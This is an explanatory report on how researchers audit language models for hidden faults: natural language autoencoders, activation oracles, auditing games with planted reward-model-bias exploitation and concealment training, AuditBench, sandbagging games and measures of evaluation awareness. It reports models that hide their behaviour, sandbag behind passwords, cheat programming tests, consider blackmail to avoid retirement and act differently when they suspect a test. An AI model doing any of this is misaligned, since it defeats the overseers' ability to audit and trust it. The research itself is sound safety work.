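Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read explanations for their themes, and give more weight to claims that recur across tokens. They ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims appearing at several of those tokens were more likely to be true. This is plausibly because neighbouring activations share the theme of the passage, so their explanations repeat it, whereas an invented name is likely to change from one explanation to the next. However, a mistake the verbalizer makes every time will also recur. The researchers could also check only claims about the text, while auditors mostly want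 to know about the model's reasoning, for which there are no known answers to check against.

### Why good reconstruction permits false claims

Deleting true claims from the explanations hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, which is some sign that false claims make an activation harder for the reconstructor to rebuild. But the pattern was too noisy to be much use for checking individual claims.

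Dingeto tested the released Qwen NLA by changing one claim at a time to a false alternative. Of 1,517 specific claims, only about 2% had a detectable effect on the reconstruction. This is a lower bound because the test is insensitive. A related check detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Still, paraphrasing an explanation barely affected its score, while masking its content words lowered it sharply, so the score seems to depend mostly on the gist.

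Zhang and Turner used Anthropic's code to train an NLA on Qwen2.5 7B, but asked Claude to write false descriptions for the warm start. The resulting NLA reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a normal one, even though a judge found only 0.7% of its claims plausible. The normal NLA's share of plausible claims was also low, falling from 21% after the warm start to 7.6% at the end of training.

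This may be partly because the false descriptions still usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. In a side experiment, Zhang and Turner kept only the final paragraph of each normal description, which covers the last token, and still got an FVE of 0.67. Their target model is small and dated, and the Opus 4.6 NLA makes far more true claims at a lower FVE of 0.61, so it's unclear how bad the problem is in the largest models. But a high FVE evidently doesn't rule it out.

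Denamganaï proved more generally that no reconstruction score can guarantee what a reader will learn from an NLA's explanations. If you consistently swap the meanings of the words in any NLA's explanations and have the reconstructor first undo the swap, every reconstruction score stays the same, but a person who takes the explanations at face value is misled.

Denamganaï then measured what readers do learn from the explanations. For each of about 95 conversations per model, an AI wrote a short true account and several fluent versions with one or two false details. Another AI had to pick out the true account using only the NLA's explanation. Its score was scaled so that 0% was its performance with mismatched evidence and 100% was a perfect ranking. It scored 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma, compared with 92–100% when it was given the conversation itself. The explanations were much better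 for telling which conversation an activation came from. Šekrst and Geld make the same distinction on philosophical grounds, arguing that a sentence can identify an activation without correctly describing what it does, much as a nickname can identify a person.

Lek and colleagues propose a partial remedy called Flow-NLA. The usual loss rewards an explanation for helping the reconstructor make a single best estimate of the activation. Flow-NLA instead adds noise to the activation and rewards the explanation for helping a model remove that noise. An explanation therefore gets credit for narrowing down the possible activations, even when their average stays the same. On three models, Flow-NLA preserved most of the gain in usefulness while limiting the growth in false claims, but it still doesn't check the explanation against the text.

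### Cost and reuse

NLAs take a lot of compute to train and use. For Gemma 3 27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, the second stage of training took 1.5 days on two machines with eight H100 GPUs each and raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. An NLA then generates about 500 tokens for each activation it explains. Explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take about 5 million generated tokens for a single layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of much longer texts, so auditors have to choose which passages to examine. Probes and sparse autoencoders are better suited to continuous monitoring because they need only a few simple operations per activation.

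Auditors may not have to train a new NLA for every version of a model. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026) reused NLAs on lightly fine-tuned versions of the models they were trained on, and reconstruction got noticeably worse only for the largest model. They also gave the NLAs the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original's, a form of model diffing that produces text. The fine-tuned models had learned to hint at a secret word without saying it, and this method recovered the word for most of them.

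### Activation oracles

An NLA describes whatever helps rebuild the activation, which may not include what the auditor wants to know. With an activation oracle, the auditor instead supplies one or more activations and a question in ordinary language, such as whether the text expresses a positive sentiment, and the oracle writes an answer.

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained oracles on about a million examples with known answers. Some were questions about a chatbot's instructions, some were yes-or-no questions about a text, and the rest required the oracle to predict the words just before or after the activations. Training uses no reconstructor or reinforcement learning, so it takes only 10 GPU-hours for a model with 8 billion parameters and 90 for one with 70 billion. The oracles were not trained on activations from fine-tuned models, yet they could extract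 some of what fine-tuning had added. On models with a secret word, an oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method. It also often guessed wrong, and its training had not taught it to express doubt.

The question put to an oracle can distort its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built oracles from NLA verbalizers and found that simply rewording the question shifted scores by about 10% in either direction. In a case involving a request to bypass electronic locks, one oracle produced an unrelated, false story about a memorable brand name. The researchers found such errors harder to spot than those of NLAs, because the question gives the oracle something to build a false answer around. They therefore give more weight to what an NLA mentions unprompted. When an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English-speaking user in Russian, the NLA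 mentioned Russian before anyone had thought to ask about it. An oracle asked whether the user was Russian could have answered yes by guessing.

Oracles can also miss information that the activations contain. *When activation oracles learn not to read* describes blind spots for particular concepts, about which the oracle usually gives confident but wrong answers. *Activation oracles significantly underperform* reports that an oracle made from a model that already has an odd behaviour rarely identifies that behaviour. This is a problem for auditors who have no version of the model from before it acquired the behaviour. *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports that better training data led to modest but significant reductions in vague and invented answers.

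### Reading or guessing

Verbalizers and oracles are language models that have a lot of their own knowledge. If an activation encodes "omelette recipe", a verbalizer could infer the usual steps and report them as if the activation encoded them too. A linear probe has much less capacity to do this.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a verbalizer might describe structure that the activation doesn't contain, and call this the most worrying possibility. They speculate that a verbalizer should be less able to draw further conclusions than a model questioned about the whole conversation, because the verbalizer receives only a single activation. They also found that explanations generally agreed with the sparse autoencoder features active at the same point.

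The reply has some merit, but an activation can carry a lot of text. NLA explanations sometimes quote whole sentences from the context, and the verbalizer can then reason about the sentences it recovers. Tests of earlier methods show how easily this reasoning can be mistaken for insight into the target. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li et al., 2025) found that on some tasks the verbalizer could do as well with the target's input text alone as with its activations, so success on those tasks reveals nothing about the target's internal state.

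Oracles did poorly when researchers removed this shortcut. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* describes a test in which a model processed each of 54 short pieces of text twice, once with all the information it needed to solve a problem and once with something missing. The words were identical, so only the activations could reveal the difference, but the oracle gave both versions the same classification in 53 of the 54 cases. In another test, on topics that Chinese models censor, the oracle sometimes revealed more without any activations than with them, evidently from its own knowledge. Evaluations of these tools should include a run without activations, which is an easy control.

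Denamganaï also tested whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer to a multiple-choice question, which cannot be determined from the conversation. Rerunning the model without the hint showed whether it had. A linear probe could find this information in the activations, but the verbalizer left it out of the NLA explanations, which never mentioned the hint.

The broadest test so far is *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include several of the NLA's developers. The paper tests whether these tools help an AI agent predict how editing a prompt would change a model's behaviour. For example, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed a small function in 26 of 30 answers when the function's parameters were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed them "a" and "b". Agents with an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder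 predicted such effects no better than agents with only the transcript. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited concept and the behaviour, but the NLA stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. These were ordinary behaviours, and many of the hints in the tools' outputs were already in the transcript. The same kinds of tools had clearly helped in earlier tests on models trained to conceal something.

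## Testing auditors on models with planted faults

Most of the evidence on how well auditing methods work comes from games in which one group of researchers plants a fault in a model and another group, or an AI agent, tries to find it.

### The 2025 blind auditing game

In 2025, Anthropic ran such a game with the model that puts chocolate in omelettes. A red team had prepared the model in secret. It learned about 52 supposed errors, or biases, of reward models from blog posts, company memos and paper abstracts about a fictional Oxford study. Some of the biases were harmless, like the one for chocolate, but others were harmful, like giving lower marks to answers that tell people to see a doctor. The red team trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases, first with example answers and then with reinforcement learning.

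According to the documents, reward models also gave extremely low scores to any answer that admitted the influence of such errors, so training a model to score highly would discourage these admissions. The red team reinforced this by training the model on prompts designed to elicit an admission, so that it would learn to resist them.

The model's use of the other five biases had already suggested that it had learned a general aim and not just 47 habits. To test this further, the researchers showed it several news articles, one of which reported a newly discovered bias, such as a preference for blocks of code, and asked it about a different article. The model sometimes worked the new preference into its answer, and did so more when the article reporting the bias was about reward models than when it was about others, such as mathematicians. The original Claude 3.5 Haiku made almost no such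 distinction.

Four teams that knew nothing about the fault or the training then investigated the model. After an open-ended stage, they had to explain why the model ended poems with a verse about the poem itself, and list other behaviours with the same cause. To pass, a team had to attribute the behaviour to the reward-model biases and identify more than 90% of those biases.

Three teams got the model's weights and samples of its training data. In the largest sample, one text in 10,000 came from the fictional documents. The members of the fourth team did not work at Anthropic and could only exchange text with the model. The table shows how long each team took to discover that the model had learned about the biases.

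| Team | Access | Route to the discovery | Hours with someone working | Total researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, training data, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) | An SAE feature for reward-model biases | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, training data, SAEs | SAEs and prefilled answers, then an SAE feature for reward-model biases | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, no SAEs | Prefilled answers, then a search of the training data | 6 | 10 |
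| 4 | Conversation only | None: the team did not find the cause | More than 14 | More than 70 |

Team 1 was a single researcher in New York, who solved the game at 10:49 in the morning, before most of the California-based team had woken up. The researcher gave the model a sentence describing it as an AI with potentially concerning behaviours, then chose to look at the SAE features active at the full stop. The researcher read almost 200 of them before finding one that the fictional documents activated most strongly. The organisers then made everyone else into Team 2.

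Team 2 began by chatting with the model and noting odd behaviour, such as a film recommendation at the end of an unrelated answer. It found an SAE feature that was active during these abrupt changes of subject, and used similar features to find other strange behaviours. When the team listed the behaviours in one prompt, the eighth most active feature was about reward-model biases.

Team 3 used prefilling, writing the first words of the model's answer for it to continue. Among hundreds of answers, the team noticed mentions of reward models and an Oxford study. It reached the documents a little sooner by luck, because the AI that wrote them kept reusing the name Carlos Mendoza. Anthropic was confident that the team was about to search for "reward model" anyway.

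All three winning teams succeeded by finding the documents. They could then read the list of biases or ask the model what it knew about the study. Team 4 noticed that the model rated itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy, but it never found the cause and identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours. The team could not rule out the more mundane explanation that somebody had trained the model to show each odd behaviour separately. It could have ruled this out by looking at the training data.

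Team 3 had the weights but never used them. Its advantage over Team 4 was the training data, so the game is better evidence for giving auditors data than for giving them access to a model's internals.

### Eight techniques, with the answer known

Anthropic then tested eight techniques on the same model. The researchers already knew what the planted fault was, so these tests show what an auditor could have found with the techniques, but not whether an auditor would have thought to try them.

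The researchers used Team 1's sentence as a query in a semantic search, which ranks documents by similarity of meaning, and one of the fictional documents ranked 20th. The search compared texts with a small, unrelated model and did not use the model under audit. Anthropic had at first taken Team 1's win as proof that SAEs could extract knowledge the model was hiding, but the SAE may only have matched one text about badly behaved AI with another.

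SAEs did better than semantic search when the starting point was an example of the behaviour, such as the chocolate omelette. The researchers also looked at the marker that opens the assistant's turn in 100 ordinary conversations. They found 83 features that were active there more than 90% of the time, two of which concerned reward-model biases. Similarity between texts can hardly explain this result. However, the researchers only thought of checking the marker after noticing one of these features there.

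The researchers also tried steering the model with each feature in turn to see which ones made the odd behaviour more or less likely. This picked out the reward-model features, but only when they steered strongly and ignored the direction of the effect, which was often the opposite of what they expected. Anthropic doubted that the same settings would work on other models.

Keyword search helped little unless the auditor already knew the keywords. Prefilling worked better. With one prefilled opening, 11% of answers mentioned reward models or the training process based on them. The model revealed the biases 1.2% of the time when made to write the user's side of the conversation, and 11.4% of the time when made to continue a text about the assistant. Adding random noise to the activations never raised the rate above 1%. These percentages probably overstate how well the techniques work, because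 the model also mentioned the biases in 2.4% of samples with no prompt at all.

Anthropic suspected that longer training in concealment would have defeated some of these methods, and a replication soon supported this. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B on the same fictional documents. After concealment training, the model almost never revealed its secret when prompted to write the user's side of a conversation or to continue a text about the assistant.

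The replication was more encouraging about SAEs. One feature was active whenever the model exploited a bias, such as by quoting a country's population in brackets or recommending a film, and also responded to the fictional documents. Goodfire had trained the SAE without those documents. But in the original Llama model the feature responded mostly to technical text, including chemistry, so a label based on that model might not have made anyone suspicious. The researchers did not run a game and don't know whether the feature would have helped an auditor.

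### Replacing the human teams

A human team can play a game like this only once. In 2025, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic replaced the teams with an AI agent that questions the model, uses auditing tools and writes a report. The agent can repeat the audit any number of times. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that it could succeed with an SAE trained on data that included the fictional documents, but failed with one trained without them. This fits the suspicion that SAEs had worked largely as a way of searching the training data.

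Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reran the game to see whether a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes activations in sentences, could succeed without that help. They trained an NLA and an SAE on general text with no fictional documents. The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did not know of the published game and used different combinations of tools. Claude Opus 4.6 graded its reports. A report passed if it established that the model knew of its odd behaviours as documented reward-model biases.

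The agent could identify the cause using only the NLA and conversation with the model. Human Team 4, which also had no training data, had not managed this, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had not seen earlier tools do it reliably. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and applied the NLA to the answer. Some of the explanations described the behaviour as a known reward-model bias, and some on other prompts mentioned the Oxford study. The NLA also improved the agent's results when the agent could search all the training data.

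The SAE did not reliably help, whichever tools it was combined with. It had features for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

Agents did better when they could search only the pretraining text, which contained the fictional documents, than when they could also search data from later training. When they had both, they seemed to assume that misalignment comes from later training and spent most of their searches on that data. With only the pretraining text, they often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost at once. The NLA didn't help in this case and was almost a distraction.

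The NLA result is the best evidence so far that a white-box tool can find a hidden aim without the data that caused it. But the verbalizer, the half of the NLA that writes the explanations, started as a copy of the faulty model, so its weights held what that model had learned even though the NLA's training text did not mention it. An auditor of a real model could also start from a copy, so the setup is fair, but the explanations may have come from recalled documents as much as from the activations. The result also depended on the layer. Explanations from NLAs trained on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned individual biases but not reward models, and an auditor who did not already know the answer would not know which layer to trust. The NLA helped the agent explain the odd behaviours but did not significantly increase the number the agent found.

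### AuditBench

All of these results come from one fault. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a much broader test, with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B that have 14 hidden behaviours between them. One model always flatters the user. Another slightly favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy, and a third gives only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic.

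Each behaviour appears in four models, because the researchers planted it in two ways and trained for concealment in two ways. They planted it with either example conversations that showed the behaviour or documents that described it. For concealment, they trained some models only on good answers that didn't reveal the behaviour. The stricter version also trained models on confessions to avoid. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, the stricter version cut the confession rate on test prompts from about 51% to about 2% in models trained on documents, and from about 9% to about 1% in models trained on conversations.

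The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could converse with the model under audit in all 13 configurations, and in 12 of them it also had one extra tool. It audited every model 16 times in each configuration, for a total of 11,648 audits. At the end of each audit it made up to ten guesses, and the audit counted as a success if any of them was right.

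With conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits (about 37% in the figures published in March 2026). It easily spotted behaviours that appear in nearly every answer, such as flattery. The best three tools, all black-box, raised the rate to between 51.6% and 58.0%. They combined techniques from the 2025 game (prefilling, writing the user's side, and continuing plain text) with a second AI that generated many varied prompts and returned all the results at once. Without the second AI, the three techniques were no better than conversation.

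White-box tools helped mainly with the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker concealment training. On these models, five tools raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. They made almost no difference on models trained on conversations with the same weaker concealment. On models with the stricter concealment training, the agent's success rate was between 3 and 4 percentage points lower with the tools. Activation oracles, which answer questions about activations, and one kind of steering were the most useful of the five. Steering the model towards honesty reduced the overall success rate the most, to 22.3%.

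One of the hidden behaviours was scepticism about proposed AI regulations. On one of the easiest models, the agent found this in 1 of 16 audits by conversation, 8 with an SAE, 14 with an activation oracle and 15 with each of two black-box tools. The SAE had revealed features related to AI governance, which gave the agent a topic to ask about. For the model that praised Anthropic's staff, no white-box tool helped, but the agent usually found the behaviour when the model wrote the user's side of the conversation, because the imaginary users introduced themselves as Anthropic researchers.

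The hardest models had learned from conversations and had the stricter concealment training. On these, 9 of the 12 tools lowered the agent's success rate, and none raised it by more than about 2 points.

### Why good evidence does not always help

Before running the agent, Sheshadri and colleagues had tested the tools without it, checking whether their output contained enough information to identify the hidden behaviour. Tools that passed this test often failed to improve the agent's results. The transcripts suggested three reasons.

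Agents did not use the tools enough. In two-thirds of the audits where the agent could have the model continue plain text, it never did so. This technique reliably revealed some behaviours when a second AI wrote the prompts, but the agent working alone found those behaviours only about 15% of the time. It also used prefilling badly, often supplying an opening that the model would probably have written anyway.

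Some tools misled the agent. A model steered towards honesty often reported faults it didn't have, and the agent investigated them. Petri also misled the agent. This automated tool from Anthropic tests models in long invented scenarios, many of them about sabotage. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them. Half of the agents with summaries asked about Petri's themes, such as self-preservation, which other agents almost never raised. Petri helped to find models that defer to users who are wrong, but the agent missed other behaviours that it would normally have found by conversation.

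The agent also failed to turn evidence into the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that just returned the expected test results. The SAE showed features about the format of programming problems, and the agent responded with general questions about puzzles and code. Another model became more and more enthusiastic during a conversation. Petri's summaries described this growing enthusiasm, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy.

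A more capable agent would probably make fewer of these mistakes, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap to narrow. Haiku 4.5 was well behind Anthropic's best models when the benchmark came out. The comparison between tools therefore depends partly on the agent's skill. The agent's weaknesses probably affected the results for white-box tools most, because those tools produce long and noisy output.

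### A game with innocent models

Every model in AuditBench has a planted fault, as did the model in the 2025 game, so neither test penalises an auditor who would report a fault in a model that has none. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included models without planted faults, and its auditors did badly.

A model sandbags when it hides what it can do, for example by deliberately failing a test of dangerous skills. A red team at AISI prepared five models for the main game. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, sandbagged unless the input contained a password. Cedar, a version of Llama 3.3 70B, had learned to imitate a much smaller Llama model and underperformed on many kinds of test. Oak underperformed only on a set of computer security challenges. The other three models did not sandbag, but two of them had distracting habits, such as using too many double negatives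 or switching languages in the middle of their reasoning.

The auditors, a blue team of three or four people, had 160 person-hours for the first phase. They read transcripts, tried prompts that might bring out better performance, and trained linear probes to detect deception in the activations. They classified one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three innocent models and wrote that they were confident only Cedar should be deployed. One of the innocent models, Yew, was a copy of a small model they already had and knew to be harmless, with extra layers that did nothing. Because Yew looked like a larger model, the blue team expected more from it and found its ordinary mistakes suspicious.

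Probes were the best method in this phase. They consistently gave Cedar high deception scores across many tests, but the blue team did not trust them enough to act on the scores. Its caution was understandable, because the probes also reacted to double negatives, as the red team had hoped. The probes failed completely on Oak. The blue team discovered this when it instructed Oak to underperform and the scores did not rise, so the failure did not mislead it.

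In the second phase, the blue team had 80 more person-hours and could train the models. It repeatedly trained the suspect model on one correct solution to a test problem, written by a stronger model, and checked how much the suspect's score on the whole test improved. Cedar's scores jumped, and the blue team's confidence that Cedar was a sandbagger rose from 25% to 96%. The team also cleared one innocent model. But training Oak on other tests had no effect, so the team dropped its earlier, correct suspicion of Oak. In the end, it judged two of the five models correctly.

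With more time, it could have done better. After the game, the researchers trained Oak on one solved security challenge, and its score rose by about 35 points. But models that weren't sandbagging sometimes improved too. One gained 10 points on a set of hard science questions, and the small model known to be harmless gained 10 on a reasoning test, so a gain after training doesn't prove sandbagging. The size of the gain can also mislead, since the password raised Oak's score by only 13 points.

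The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* reports that none of the ten methods tested during or after the game could reliably detect sandbagging. However, training on a single solution restored the full performance of both sandbagging models in every test. That may be enough for a developer who only wants to know how dangerous a model could be. The institute still considers detection important because a model that sandbags may be deceptive in other ways. Training on solutions is also difficult for open-ended tasks with no clear correct answer, and outside testers often lack the necessary access.

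The red team was free to design models to fool the auditors, and five models are too few to give an error rate. But the mistakes with Yew and the other models without planted faults are a reason for caution about the results of the other games, where there was always a real fault to find.

### Hidden biases in medical advice

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, planted faults that a medical model might pick up by accident. They trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to favour a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women, aggressive treatment for young patients, or low doses for Asian patients. An AI agent audited 163 of these models, and another AI scored the agent's description of each bias from 1 to 5.

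White-box tools helped with some biases but not others. For racial bias, the agent scored higher when given an SAE, steering towards honesty, or the Jacobian lens, which lists words that an activation is likely to lead to. In one case, the lens showed "Asians" and "ethnicity" next to "dosage" and "minimal", and the agent correctly reported underdosing. Without the lens, it had described only unsound medical decisions in general.

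Steering lowered the average score for age by 0.21. One steered model made up a lithium prescription, and in one audit the agent spent its whole investigation on a supposed link between bipolar disorder and lithium. It never tested the patient's age, although conversation alone had partly revealed the same model's bias.

The race bias was already the easiest to find without white-box tools. When models gave the biased answer, their written reasoning openly used the patient's race 79% of the time, compared with 9% for age. Steering did harm where the reasoning revealed little, which is where auditors most need help.

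### Whether planted faults resemble accidental ones

Planted faults are easier to find than accidental ones in some ways. In half of AuditBench, as in the 2025 game, the training documents stated the fault outright. Planting a fault also usually involves brief training on one narrow subject. Minder and colleagues (2025), cited by Sheshadri and colleagues, found that such training leaves clear traces in the activations. A tool that detects these traces could do well in a game but miss a fault that developed gradually.

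Concealment training, by contrast, makes planted faults harder to find. Most accidental faults presumably arise without months of training to withstand interrogation, and a developer's data will rarely contain innocent habits chosen to confuse auditors. In the sandbagging game, the red team trained underperformance directly into the models, so the models didn't need to reason about it in writing. The AI Security Institute thinks a truly deceptive model would probably have to work out when and how to sandbag, which might give it away. Taylor and colleagues add that such a model could also be harder to catch if it adapted to the auditors' attempts to bring out its abilities.

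The method used to plant a fault can also change which auditing tools appear to work. In *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), Szablewski and colleagues planted the same harmless quirks with different training methods and found that the method strongly and unpredictably affected the results of interpretability tools. Wang and colleagues investigated whether the damage that training does to the rest of the model could explain this. One model from that study showed its quirk about as often as another but could no longer hold an ordinary conversation without repeating itself. Researchers normally test a planted fault only by measuring how often the behaviour appears, which doesn't detect this damage.

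Wang and colleagues then retrained 80 models from another collection, in which each model follows a hidden rule, such as one about when to buy a car. The originals had learned from correct answers alone, while the new versions learned from pairs of better and worse answers, which did less damage to their general abilities. In the models whose abilities recovered most, the logit lens, which reads an activation as a prediction of the next word, also tended to become more useful for finding the rule. Among the models with the gender bias, however, the Jacobian lens revealed less of the bias in those that conversed better. These are only correlations, and they don't provide a simple way to correct the results of earlier games.

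Wang and colleagues recommend checking that a model with a planted fault still resembles the original in its knowledge, conversation, reasoning and activations. Training on pairs of answers helps, as does blending the trained model's weights with the original's. Blending preserved most of the planted bias and undid some of the damage. These steps make the model more realistic, but its fault is still one that somebody deliberately trained in. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that nobody knows which training method best imitates the faults of future models, and recommend testing every auditing tool on models made in many different ways.

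## Measuring whether a model thinks it is being tested

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, whether or not its output mentions this. Even a skilled auditor can get a misleading result if the model behaves well because it recognises the test. This is a problem for every behavioural test, because such tests are meant to predict what the model will do in real use.

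Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it thinks are real and in none of those it thinks are tests. If it recognises 90% of an auditor's tests, the auditor will measure a misbehaviour rate of 1%. Running more tests would make this estimate more precise but would not correct the error.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a report on the model and its pre-release tests, measures seriously harmful actions that a model takes after concluding that its situation isn't real. Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 were significantly less likely to do this than Mythos 5. An auditor who knows only that a model suspected a test therefore can't tell whether it would have behaved better or worse without that suspicion.

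This uncertainty already affects how developers and testers interpret results. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model they tested after an incident in a security evaluation, but disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI's newer models can often tell when they are in a test, and that inconsistent data or tool responses can reveal that it is a test.

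### Why a model's silence is weak evidence

The simplest way to look for evaluation awareness is to search a model's answers and written reasoning for remarks about tests. Anthropic did this in about 4,100 automated investigations of Mythos 5.1 and found roughly as much speculation about being tested as in earlier models.

A model that remarks on being tested has at least considered the possibility. Silence is much weaker evidence that it hasn't, because a model may need little or no written reasoning to recognise a test. In February 2026, the blogger thezvi predicted in *Claude Opus 4.6* that future Opus models would get better at spotting tests but mention them less, partly because the fact that they were being tested would be too obvious to need saying. However, at least one later Claude model, Sonnet 5, mentioned tests significantly more than its predecessors, Anthropic reported in June.

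A model may also think it is being tested without saying so in its reasoning. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the best models it had tested at controlling what its written reasoning contains. How often a model mentions tests is also a different measure from how well it can recognise them. AISI found that a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned being tested unprompted less often than Sonnet 4.5, although both could distinguish tests from real use.

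An auditor could ask the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that this might work, but they caution that the question lets the model connect clues it hadn't connected at the time, and that a deceptive model might not answer honestly.

### Looking for awareness in activations

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead looked for unspoken awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 with a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes activations in sentences but often invents details. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, the model reads that an engineer named Kyle is going to retire it and is having an affair. The test checks whether the model will blackmail Kyle to stay in service. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 decided against blackmail and never mentioned a test in its reasoning. But an NLA explanation of its activations read "this feels like a constructed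 scenario designed to manipulate me".

One striking explanation could be an invention, so the researchers turned the method into a measurement:

1. They picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, leaving out its calls to tools.
2. The NLA wrote an explanation of the activation at each of these tokens.
3. An automated grader marked each explanation as showing evaluation awareness or not.
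4. The transcript counted as aware if the grader had marked at least one of the 50 explanations.

The grader had to distinguish explanations that referred to a test from those that only described the task. For example, it counted "Consistent with swebench task format" as referring to a test, because it names a well-known set of programming problems, but not "methodically analyzing Django/sentry code". Two of the researchers labelled 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them.

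The grader judges 50 explanations per transcript, and marking any one of them is enough to count the transcript as aware. If it wrongly marked 3% of explanations, with each error independent of the others, it would count about 78% of ordinary transcripts as aware. It counted only 4% of ordinary coding sessions as aware, so it must wrongly mark far fewer than 3% of explanations of ordinary text.

The researchers had no correct answers to compare these results with, so they varied the conditions in three ways that should affect whether the model believes it is being tested, and checked whether the measure changed as expected.

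The researchers first compared seven alignment evaluations and nine capability evaluations with transcripts from real use. The transcripts included coding sessions at Anthropic, conversations from users who had agreed to let the company train on their data, and conversations that Anthropic had flagged for harmful content or attempts to get round safeguards. The flagged conversations were harder to distinguish from tests because they can look a lot like alignment evaluations.

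The measure marked 2 of the 50 transcripts of real coding use (4%), and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The researchers treated 4% as an approximate noise level. The measure marked more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test. The model mentioned a test in more than 5% of transcripts only on the blackmail evaluation.

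These results are good evidence that Opus 4.6 often registers signs of a test without mentioning them. However, 5% is a low threshold, and with only 50 coding transcripts, the true noise level could plausibly be from about 0.5% to 14%. An evaluation that scored just over 5% may therefore not differ from ordinary coding.

The researchers then steered the model towards or away from awareness of being tested by adding or subtracting vectors at every layer, scaled to a tenth of the average length of a middle-layer activation. They had computed these vectors for the pre-release audit of Opus 4.6 by comparing activations for a prompt that said the model was being tested with those for a matched control prompt. On all six evaluations they tried, steering towards awareness raised the measure and steering away lowered it. This happened even on MMLU and GPQA Diamond, two knowledge tests where the model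 never mentioned being tested.

The steering result is less convincing than the comparison with real use. The researchers added the vectors at every layer, including the one the NLA reads, so the explanations may have mentioned tests just because the vectors put that information there. This could happen even if the model's later layers ignored it.

Finally, the researchers had Claude rewrite the user prompts in eleven evaluations to be more realistic. One GPQA question gave measurements of an unknown compound and four possible answers. The new version was written as if by someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted to know which of four it was. The rewritten prompts scored equal or lower on the measure in all eleven evaluations, though several differences were within the noise.

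Rewriting changes only the text, whereas steering changes the activations directly. But the new question also looks less like an exam, so an NLA that only detected exam questions would produce the same result. The low rate for flagged conversations is some evidence against this explanation, because those conversations resemble alignment tests but come from real users. Still, the measure can't fully distinguish between a model recognising a type of text and believing it is being tested.

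### Why the figures are not probabilities

On the blackmail evaluation, the NLA found awareness of being tested less often than the model mentioned it. This is partly because 50 random tokens from a response thousands of tokens long could easily miss a short remark about a test. But the NLA's explanations also showed no awareness at tokens right next to such remarks. This is a more serious problem, because it means the NLA missed much of the model's stated awareness on the only evaluation with enough of it for a useful comparison.

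The percentages also depend on how many tokens the researchers sample, even if the model's belief stays the same. Suppose 1% of the explanations in a long transcript would mention a test. A random sample of 50 explanations would have about a 40% chance of including at least one that does, and a sample of 500 would have a more than 99% chance.

The measure counts a transcript if any of the 50 explanations shows awareness, a threshold that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call arbitrary. They warn that a score of 20% doesn't mean the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time, and they recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions. They also note that other tools, such as linear probes, might detect unspoken awareness.

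### Suppressing the belief

A model might recognise a test and behave as it would have anyway. To find out whether recognition affects its behaviour, auditors can run an alignment test normally, then repeat it while suppressing the model's internal representation of being in a test, by subtracting vectors like those from the Opus 4.6 audit. If the model misbehaves more in the second run, its belief that it was being tested may have been restraining it.

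Anthropic introduced this check in 2025 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had scored 0% for misalignment on the company's existing tests. Suppression made the model misbehave somewhat more in some cases.

A related experiment that year, on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, changed the written reasoning instead of the activations. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights september 25* reports that removing signs of evaluation awareness from the reasoning raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and that inserting such signs lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. The researchers had trained the models not to scheme, which also increased how often they expressed evaluation awareness, from 0.9% to 5.5% in o4-mini and from 2.3% to 4.5% in o3. Some of the apparent improvement from the training may therefore have come from better recognition of tests.

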